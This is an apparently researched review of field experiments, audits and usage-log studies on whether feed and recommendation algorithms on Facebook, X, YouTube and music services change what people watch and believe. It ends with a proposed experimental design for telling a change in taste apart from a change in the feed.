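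Most of the experiments did not test the second link, from behaviour back to recommendations. Luo and colleagues came closest, because the treated users' feeds still differed after the boost ended. Their estimate may be too low, since the platform trains its models on everyone's behaviour. If the treated users' clicks also made certain videos rank higher for the control group, the difference between the groups would shrink.

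These results neither establish a preference loop nor rule one out, because most of the experiments would have recorded a change of taste only as more plays or purchases. Thumbs ratings and expected ratings measure taste more directly, but people give them while using the service whose influence the researchers want to measure.

Netflix's experiment had enough participants for a large survey of their interests. If Netflix had sent a survey to 1% of them and one in five had answered, it would have had about 17,000 responses, nearly twice the number of participants in the four experiments that Liu and colleagues ran on their copy of YouTube.

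## Field experiments on what people think

Political researchers have run field experiments that change what thousands of people see on a live platform and then survey their opinions. Netflix's experiment had no such survey. The results seem to conflict. Two experiments on Meta's platforms in 2020 found no detectable effect on political attitudes, while later experiments on X found small effects.

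Most of these studies measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. People usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Other effects are in standard deviations, where an effect of 0.1 would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th.

### Turning the algorithm down on Facebook and Instagram

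During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the researchers found no significant effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

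Replacing a whole algorithm changes several things at once, and their effects could cancel out. Seeing more untrustworthy posts might push someone's opinions one way, while seeing fewer insults and spending less time on Facebook might push them the other way.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, made a narrower change in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they lowered the ranking of everything the treated group's feeds showed from friends, Pages and groups that a Meta classifier estimated to share the user's politics. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (about 143 posts a day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (about 92 posts a day). The share from sources with opposing politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources with no clear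 leaning rose more.

After the election, Nyhan and colleagues surveyed participants on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimated effects were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight.

The treated group's behaviour changed without any detectable change in their political opinions. They engaged less with like-minded sources overall, because they saw fewer of their posts, but they were more likely to respond to the posts they did see. A post had to overcome a heavy penalty to reach them, so those that got through were probably the ones they would have liked most anyway, though scarcity may have increased their appetite.

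Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons why the experiment had no detectable effect on opinions. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw, so even a large change to the feed may have altered only a small part of the political information a person received. Persuasion is also especially hard during a heated election. The experiment could not undo what years of using Facebook might already have done, although the researchers found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been members.

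### Emergency changes during the experiment

Meta was also changing its algorithm while these experiments ran. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) objects that Guess and colleagues did not account for temporary emergency measures meant to limit false claims of voter fraud, and shows that these measures reduced misinformation. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* quotes Bagchi and colleagues' complaint that the public does not know the exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes. *Science* published the critique alongside an editorial and a reply from Guess and colleagues, Courthouse News reported.

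The random assignment remains valid despite the emergency measures, since both groups lived through the same election on the same platforms. But changes to the ranking would mostly have affected people who still had the algorithmic feed. For part of the study, Guess and colleagues may therefore have compared a chronological feed with an unusually calm algorithmic one. If the ordinary algorithm influences opinions, the experiment could have underestimated its effect.

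The critique measured misinformation rather than attitudes, so it gives a reason to doubt the null result but no evidence of an effect. It is also a weaker objection to the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, because both groups used the algorithmic feed throughout and the large difference in like-minded posts between them lasted except during a two-day technical fault.

Meta's involvement raises a separate concern about independence. Under the terms of the collaboration, Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis. Those terms protect the reporting of the results, but they don't stop a company from changing its product during a study.

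### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their 2023 experiment on X without the company's help. They randomly assigned people to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 3,759 (76%) had previously been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 (24%) had been using the chronological one. The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

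Switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed moved an index of attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The shift is consistent with the posts people saw, since the algorithm showed them more conservative posts than the chronological feed did.

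Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A full reversal of the effect of switching it on would have moved the index by about −0.12, but it moved by +0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain this, because three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment. Chance is also unlikely to explain the asymmetry, since a rough calculation from the published results puts the gap between the estimate and a full reversal at nearly three times its standard error.

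Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or on which party people identified with. Most of the change in views on policy and news came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. People seem to have changed their minds about particular issues in the news without changing their political side.

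### A changed opinion or a changed feed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow, the earlier example of stored state. People who switch the algorithm off still follow the conservative activists they found through it, so they keep seeing much of the same political content.

The new follows are probably too few to account for the whole change in opinion. Switching the algorithm on led only 3.7 more people in every hundred to follow any conservative account. If only those people had changed their minds, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to produce the average effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, but much of the influence probably came directly from the algorithmic feed.

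The size of the lasting change in content is also uncertain. The 3.7 extra followers per hundred could not alone produce the 9-point rise in conservative accounts' share of people's chronological feeds, even if those followers then saw only posts from conservative accounts. Additional follows by existing followers, or differences in how the researchers classified posts and accounts, could explain the gap. The estimate could also be too high, since its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

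The survey answers are still evidence that recommendations changed what people thought, which is the first step in a preference loop. It is less clear whether the new opinions would last without more posts to reinforce them. Suppose an opinion would fade by half each month on its own, but posts from newly followed accounts sustain it. A survey could not distinguish it from an opinion that would last without those posts.

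The opinions of people who had used the algorithm before the study did not change when they stopped using it, and the researchers infer from this that its effects persist. Those opinions might have lasted by themselves, the accounts these people followed might have sustained them, or seven weeks might have been too short for them to fade. The algorithm might also never have changed these people's opinions. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again.

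That last possibility matters because participants had chosen their original feeds. Those who began with the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it could not adjust for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. Since the algorithmic feed is the default, many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before, so the experiment may not show what happens when someone first uses it.

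In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the effects to greater engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. This plausibly explains why the algorithm promoted these posts, since it may have selected them only because they attracted attention. But amplification alone doesn't explain why people gave different answers about Ukraine. Something in the posts must have changed their views, or at least what came to mind when they answered.

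### Whether followed accounts explain the Facebook results

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why Guess and colleagues found no political effects on Meta's platforms. People who moved to a chronological feed kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed while using the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and so stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed there. Political polarisation fell, though leaving Facebook also changes other parts of a person's day.

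This explanation fits Nyhan and colleagues' experiment less well. The experiment reduced how much people saw from the like-minded accounts they already followed, yet their opinions did not change. The remaining 92 posts a day may have been enough to maintain people's views, or those views may no longer have needed support. Like-minded posts may also have had little effect in the first place.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest another kind of asymmetry. For ethical reasons, they reduced exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it, and they accept that an increase might worsen polarisation more than a reduction lessens it. A tenth post making the same argument may add little to the first nine, so removing it may change little, whereas a new argument can still persuade. This explanation does not depend on which accounts people follow.

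### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of both increasing and decreasing people's exposure to hostile political posts. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four counted as hostile. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts down for some people and adding more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

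People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The experiment had enough participants to detect effects of about this size, but both confidence intervals come close to zero. Most participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

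The two effects were about equal, even though one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw only 23% more. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts, the increase should have cooled people's feelings by only about half a degree. Piccardi and colleagues added posts that matched the reader's own politics, which may have made the posts more influential. These results would support the idea that adding content has more effect than removing it, but the margins of error are too wide to establish a difference.

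Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys in the feed. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger in these surveys by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4, but had no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. The change in feelings about the other party lasted at least until the next day, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted longer.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension for about six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted toxic posts. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard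 deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

The effect Stray and colleagues found after months was not much larger than the one found after a week in the other experiment. One might expect a much larger effect if small changes in opinion kept reinforcing themselves, so the result counts somewhat against a fast runaway loop. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different content, and the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The result also shows that a small effect can persist for months while the new ranking remains in place, though the researchers did not test what happens after the ranking is removed.

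Although polarisation fell, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. They also spent slightly more time on X and slightly less on Facebook and Reddit. Anyone judging the ranking changes only by time spent would therefore have reached different conclusions on different sites, even though the changes had the same aim on all three.

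### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because all three are compatible with a small effect that only some of the studies could detect. The effect of 0.027 standard deviations in Stray and colleagues' study is well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. It is also within the margin of error around Gauthier and colleagues' estimate for partisanship and affective polarisation, which is roughly 0.035 either way. The near-zero effects that Liu and colleagues found on their copy of YouTube are also compatible with a small effect.

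The choice of content probably matters too. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts selected for hostility, which made up about a tenth of the ordinary feed. Switching to a chronological feed or demoting everything from like-minded friends mostly reorders posts that have nothing to do with hating the other party. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%, so their experiment did little to test what happens when most of the hostility disappears.

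A feed's effect also depends on the kind of opinion. Over the same seven weeks and in the same people, Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views about a war and a criminal investigation, but no change in feelings about political parties. Views about such events depend on recent news, and a feed can change which facts and arguments a person hears, whereas feelings about parties have usually built up over years. A null result on polarisation is therefore not evidence that a feed has no political influence.

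### Nudging YouTube or its users

Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tried to change news viewing in two ways. For one group, a browser extension played news videos every ten minutes in a tab the user could not see, so that YouTube would record an interest in news that the user had not expressed. For another, it showed a banner about the benefits of watching news. The intervention lasted two weeks, with a week of observation before and after, and the main analysis covers 1,188 people.

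The banner had no detectable effect, perhaps because participants already agreed that news was important. Changing the recorded history had a large one:

| Group with altered histories | News as a share of recommendations | News as a share of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Week before | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| During the intervention | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week after | 19.0% | 8.7% |

In the week after the intervention, YouTube still had the altered history and kept recommending a lot of news, but news viewing fell by more than half. News's share of viewing was 57% of its share of recommendations before the experiment and 46% afterwards. People were no more inclined than before to watch the news they were offered, which suggests that the lasting effect came from YouTube's profile of them rather than a new taste for news. However, the final week fell around Christmas and New Year for most participants,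 when people may have wanted less news than usual.

Yu and colleagues also estimated both links of the loop from day to day. Each extra percentage point of news in recommendations led to 0.16 points more news in viewing, and each extra point in viewing led to 0.02 points more in the next day's recommendations. They describe this as a reinforcing loop that amplifies the intervention, but the amplification is tiny. In the simple loop of exposure and clicks, a = 0.16 and b = 0.02 would turn an initial push of 10 points into 10.03. The second link is probably stronger over longer periods, because YouTube learns from more than one day of viewing, but even a link ten times as strong would add only about 3% to the push.

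The extra news had no detectable effect on political participation, belief in true and false claims, polarisation or support for democratic norms. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on viewing, because the researchers estimated the effect on attitudes by comparing people who had watched different amounts of news, and those people may have differed in other ways. The treated group also watched only about one more news video per active day for two weeks, which may be too little to change anyone's politics.

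### Which links the experiments tested

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Effect on opinions | Links tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed instead of the algorithm | None detected | Content to opinion |
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | None detected | Content to opinion |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm on or off | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off | Content to opinion, and content to follows to later content |
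| Piccardi and colleagues, X | More or fewer hostile posts | About 2 degrees of warmth towards the other party | Content to opinion |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five alternative rankings | 0.027 standard deviations less affective polarisation | Content to opinion |
| Yu and colleagues, YouTube | News in the viewing history, or a banner | None detected | Recommendations to viewing and back, with opinions measured separately |

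None of these experiments traced a complete preference loop. Yu and colleagues traced a complete loop, but only for viewing. Gauthier and colleagues came closest for opinions, since switching on X's algorithm changed both what people thought and which accounts supplied their later posts. But they surveyed opinions only at the beginning and end, so they can't tell whether people changed their minds before or after they followed conservative accounts. If people changed their minds first, the new opinions would be part of the loop, but if they followed the accounts first, the opinions could be a by-product of a loop that ran through clicks and follows.

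These experiments also don't measure a slower feedback loop, in which ranking algorithms change what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Guess and colleagues could not capture this effect. When only a few thousand people get a different feed, politicians and journalists have no reason to post differently. If a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, some of them probably would change what they post, and the effect on opinion could be larger than any of these experiments found.

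## Usage logs, audits and surveys

The political field experiments lasted about six months at most, but recommendations could take years to change someone's tastes. Usage logs can cover those years, and they include people who would never join an experiment. But nobody assigned the recommendations at random, so researchers need another way to estimate what people would have watched or wanted without them.

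### What a log can miss

A count of clicks on recommendations, like Netflix's viewing figures, can overstate a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who is looking at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat that she might well have searched for anyway.

A log can also make a platform look less influential than it is. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) uses six months of data from a mobile news app. Of 11,440 clicks by users who had a logged recommendation list for the day of the click, only 11.3% were on an article in that list. Lists of the same length drawn at random from everything the system recommended that day would have contained 9.1% of the clicked articles. About two thirds of all clicks came through headline sections, which also make some articles easier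 to find than others. The log doesn't show whether users saw the recommendation list, or whether the list came before the click.

The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles and 69% of clicked ones. This difference may overstate how much users narrowed a varied feed, because most of the clicks did not come from that feed and someone who opens only two articles can't cover more than two categories. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks, the gap on one measure of variety almost disappeared among people with at least ten clicks. On another measure, clicks were still somewhat more concentrated than recommendations.

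### Bots with a real person's history

A viewing history shows what someone watched but not what YouTube would have chosen for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts, or bots, to find out. They took 125 histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

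On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and larger for viewers of far-right videos. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003 points, on a scale where videos' scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so 20 more would increase it by half to three quarters of a standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for people who mostly watched far-left videos.

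This is good evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations did not lead people to more extreme videos in early 2023, when the experiment ran. But the recommender could still have influenced what extreme viewers watched. Suppose three of the 30 videos in Gina's sidebar are far-right, and she always picks one of those three. A bot choosing at random from the same sidebar would pick a far-right video only 10% of the time. The recommender would look moderate by comparison, even though it supplied every far-right video Gina watched.

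The method also can't show where Gina's taste came from. Suppose she held far-right views before she used YouTube, while Hugo acquired his over five years of following its recommendations. If their last 60 videos are the same, bots trained on those videos will get the same recommendations, and the experiment will produce the same result for both people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person and the bot the user's "preference", but it measures only how far the person's current choices differ from what the recommender would supply. The bots isolate how engagement affects exposure, but they have no tastes of their own, so they can't test what exposure does to a person.

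In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how long YouTube's recommendations kept reflecting an interest the viewer had dropped. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's, however long the far-right history had been. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

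These figures suggest roughly how long the system's stored profile of a user lasts. For someone who watches five videos a day, the sidebar would take about six days to adjust. But the bots did months of viewing in two or three days, so the experiment can't show whether the passage of time matters as well as the number of videos. The estimate also assumes that the user stops watching far-right videos completely. A real person who still clicks on one occasionally would keep renewing the old profile.

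The results of this kind of audit depend heavily on the starting history. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared recommendations to real users with those from clean browsers and YouTube's programming interface. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos got more pro-vaccine and less irrelevant content than the automated methods indicated. Bots have also produced conflicting results about whether YouTube leans left or right. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent audits agree that there are no extremist rabbit holes but still disagree about the direction of any political skew.

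The moderating effect may also be specific to YouTube's system. Ghasemian and colleagues took the sidebar videos recorded in the bot experiments and asked three language models to reorder them to suit each person's recent viewing. For people who had watched conspiratorial or extremist videos, two of the three models moved such videos up the list. Instructing the models to diversify the list and demote such content substantially reduced the problem in all three.

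### Replying to posts that conflict with one's values

Audits of X have compared the feed with users' stated values. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024. Participants reported their values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then examined which posts from followed accounts X was more likely to promote to the algorithmic feed.

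Researchers compared each person's ranking of 19 values with the values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
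| Posts users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to promote the posts that matched those values less closely. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the difference. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them. If the algorithm treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will show them more annoying posts, which will attract more replies.

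Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, but code that X published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At the highest weight, replies would have accounted for about two thirds of the weighted total if every other action had been a like. But X may have changed the weights before the study, and it has since rebuilt its ranking system.

The evidence for the complete loop is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues had value labels for only 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them. On average, replies conflicted with users' values only among Democrats, and only slightly. The study also seems to measure how much X promoted each value across all participants, rather than to each person. A general tilt towards posts about tradition and rules, and away from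 posts about caring, could therefore produce a mismatch even if nobody's replies affected their own feed. The researchers say their explanation still needs a causal test.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users more directly what they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

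Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it did better on engagement even though users said they liked its political tweets less.

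Both studies are evidence of an outcome that doesn't accurately reflect people's tastes, as in an outcome loop. They are also some evidence against the idea that years of seeing angry posts had given people a taste for more of them, because people with that taste would probably say they wanted such posts. But each study looked at feeds at one point in time, after the algorithm had already influenced them, partly by affecting which accounts people followed.

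Ranking by what people say they want would have trade-offs too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' answers, hostility fell, but mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a platform with more posts might do better.

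### How far to trust what people say

Survey questions can measure different kinds of preference. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* distinguishes what people actually want from what they ideally want. In its experiment, people were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But recommendations based on their ideal preferences left them feeling better off and more willing to use the service again. Someone who enjoys a sensational article but regrets reading it may have an actual preference for it without an ideal one. A platform that replaces clicks with surveys therefore still has to decide which kind of preference to ask about.

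People may also misjudge their own feeds. In the study by Epstein and colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans thought X promoted posts that fitted their values, but on average it did the opposite. Answers about feeds in general are therefore probably less reliable than answers about particular posts.

In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds*, 46% of Americans said they preferred a chronological feed and 26% an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological and 44% algorithmic. A single survey can't separate the possible explanations for this difference. Heavy use may give people a taste for algorithmic feeds, as in a preference loop. People who already like such feeds may use social media more. Heavy users may also get better recommendations because the system has more data about them.

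Agreement between people's answers and their behaviour can also be misleading. In Park's news data, the category each person clicked on most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. When Park paired people's clicks with other users' stated interests, the figure was still 62%, largely because many people like the same popular categories.

Surveying the same people repeatedly removes some of these problems. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) combined two large repeated surveys with records of participants' browsing. These data allow the same person's answers to be compared at times of heavier and lighter use, so fixed differences between people can't explain the result. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study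 measured platform use rather than exposure to recommendations, so it can't show what would have happened with a different algorithm.

### Why listening changes over the years

Music services have some of the longest records of individual behaviour. In *Soundtracks of Our Lives*, Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) studied how listening changes with age, using 15 years of Last.fm data on more than 40,000 users and over half a billion plays. Such long records can reveal gradual changes that no experiment has run long enough to detect, but the changes have several possible causes.

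Suppose jazz rises from 10% to 20% of Ana's listening over ten years. Recommendations may have changed her taste, but getting older may have too. *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019) found that rock's share of listening peaked at about 20% among 15- and 16-year-olds, while electronic music's share was lowest at that age. Because these figures compare different people, they mix the effects of age with those of growing up at different times. Following the same people over time doesn't fully solve this, because everyone born in a given year turns 30 in the same calendar year, and a change in their listening then could come from their age or from whatever happened that year.

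The available music also changes. *Environmental Changes and the Dynamics of Musical Identity* (2019) found that listeners of all ages mostly stream current music, but particularly like music released when they were between 10 and 20. Someone who only likes new releases will play different songs every year even if their taste stays the same. The study also found that people who moved shifted slightly towards the listening habits of their new surroundings, so friends, concerts and local radio may matter too.

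The service may also have started recommending more jazz to Ana. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (2023) adjusts for the share of each person's monthly plays that came from recommendations, as well as for the calendar month and how new the songs were. This helps, but a song that Ana first heard through a recommendation may later count as her own choice when she searches for it. The study's measure of taste is also calculated from the songs each person played, so it doesn't separate a change in taste from a change in listening.

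### How ranking changes what people post

The recommender may itself cause changes in what is available, through the slower loop that the political experiments could not measure. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages and people learn from this what kind of post spreads, which gradually changes what everyone can see.

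Angry posts could become more common even if readers' tastes and the ranking rule stay the same. Suppose 20% of posts are angry, each angry post gets twice as much attention as a calm one, and the angry share of new posts in each round equals the share of attention that angry posts got in the previous round. The angry share of posts then rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% over the next four rounds.

An experiment run after the fourth round would miss most of this effect. It would find 80% angry posts in the chronological feed and 89% in the ranked feed, a difference of nine percentage points, but the chronological feed would contain only 20% if ranking had never existed. Milli and colleagues may also have underestimated the long-run effect of Twitter's algorithm, because they compared it with a chronological feed full of posts by people who had already adapted to the algorithm.

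Clementson's article is a commentary that gives a reason to look for this effect but doesn't measure it. The political scientist Kevin Munger goes further and argues that audience feedback to the people who produce content is by far the largest effect of social media. But writers on a chronological feed can also see which posts get the most likes, so some of the change in what they post would probably happen without a ranking algorithm. To measure the algorithm's share, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities of writers and readers and follow what the writers post.

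## How to tell which loop is operating

A platform can learn much more about its own influence by experimenting with its recommendations than by studying old logs. If its users have started watching more baking videos, it may want to know whether its recommendations changed their tastes or only their viewing. It can show extra baking videos to a random half of a sample, stop the promotion, and then compare the two halves' tastes outside the feed, checking whether any change extends to baking videos it never promoted. Outside auditors can do much of this with a browser extension that reorders people's feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X.

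### Randomise exposure

Either loop should lead the exposed group to watch more baking videos, so this comparison measures the size of the effect but does not identify which loop caused it.

The first screen Ana sees after the feed changes is more informative, because she has not yet watched any of the extra videos and they have had almost no chance to change her taste. A jump in clicks at that moment is an effect on outcomes. Later changes in the effect are harder to interpret, because people may click on something only while it is new, or may need time to get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) accepts the latest measurement as the long-run effect only if the effect has levelled off before the experiment ends.

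Starting people on the new feed at different times helps measure effects that build up. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, describe a method called cookie-cookie-day, which compares people who have had the new feed from the start with people who get it for the first time today. Suppose that on day 28 the first group watches 30% of the baking videos on its screens and the newcomers watch 26%. Both groups have the same feed that day, so the four extra percentage points come from the first group's previous 27 days with it. The gap could reflect a new taste, a habit or a better-trained profile.

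People leaving the platform can also create a gap. Suppose half of the users have a taste for baking videos of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and a month of baking videos drives away half of the less keen users. The average taste of those who remain rises from 0.50 to 0.57, although nobody's taste has changed. The platform should try to survey everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left.

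### Stop and keep measuring

The platform next returns both groups to the same ranking rules and tracks their choices for several weeks. If the extra videos affected only what people clicked while they were shown, the difference between the groups should disappear at once. If the videos changed tastes, the exposed group should keep choosing more baking videos, though the gap may shrink as other influences affect what people watch.

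A lasting difference can still be misleading, as in the sleep-reminder experiment, where the system had probably learned more about its users. Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts to investigate this:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of them watched.

Suppose the unexposed group gets 40 baking videos a week and watches 12 of them, or 30%, while the exposed group watches 18. If the exposed group gets 60 videos, it also watches 30%, which suggests that the system's memory is responsible because it keeps more baking videos in the feed. If the exposed group gets 40, it watches 45%, and the people themselves have probably changed. But the share watched can also rise because the system has learned which baking videos suit each person.

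The platform can also check whether the loop is complete by looking at the number of videos recommended. If the extra videos changed what people watched but not what the platform later recommended, it has found an influence on users but not a feedback loop.

The follow-up period needs to last until the system stops basing recommendations on the user's earlier behavior. In the bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, an old interest disappeared from YouTube's sidebar after about 30 videos, which a light user might take more than a week to watch. But a real change of taste may fade before a long follow-up ends. A taste can also go unnoticed if the ordinary feed contains nothing that would satisfy it.

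### Measure taste outside the feed

The most direct measure is a blind choice. Both groups see the same 20 videos in random order, without predicted ratings, view counts or account names, and know that the system does not learn from their choices. The groups should choose differently if the recommendations changed their tastes, but not if they changed only the feed. The videos should be new and come from unfamiliar accounts, because otherwise the exposed group might pick a presenter they recognise. A habit of clicking on anything about baking could still produce a difference, so it helps to ask people afterwards how much they enjoyed what they chose.

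Researchers can tell a new taste from new information by asking people how they expect to rate items they have not tried. If Ana has learned that one baking series is good, her expected rating should rise mainly for that series. If she has come to like baking, her expected ratings should rise for baking programmes in general, and so should the ratings she gives after watching them.

One practical design is the MovieLens beliefs survey, in which Aridor and colleagues asked users about eight films at a time: three picked at random from the month's pool, four from the user's 100 highest predicted ratings, and one recent release. The films with high predicted ratings were also likely to be recommended, so the researchers could compare users' beliefs before and after a recommendation. The site also recorded every question users ignored, so researchers can check how those who answered differed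 from those who did not.

Researchers need to know when a user answered a survey as well as what the answer was. The news app that Park studied stored only the current version of each user's stated interests, which users could revise at any time. A stated interest in sport could therefore have come before or after months of sports recommendations. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording answers before the experiment begins.

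Another check is what people do outside the platform. Someone who has come to like baking may search for recipes, borrow cookery books or watch baking programmes on another service. A change in her feed alone should not make her do these things. However, a feed full of baking videos could satisfy her interest so well that she searches less elsewhere, which would hide a change of taste.

### Test related items that the system never recommended

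Before the experiment, the platform can set aside a random half of its baking videos and recommend them to neither group. If exposure gave people a taste for baking, the exposed group should choose these videos more often than the other group in a blind test afterwards. If exposure affected only people's choices of the promoted videos, the two groups should choose the set-aside videos equally often. The MovieLens experiment used control films in a similar way.

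The timing matters because people have limited time. While the promotion is running, the promoted videos may displace the withheld ones, so people could watch the withheld videos less even as they grow fonder of baking.

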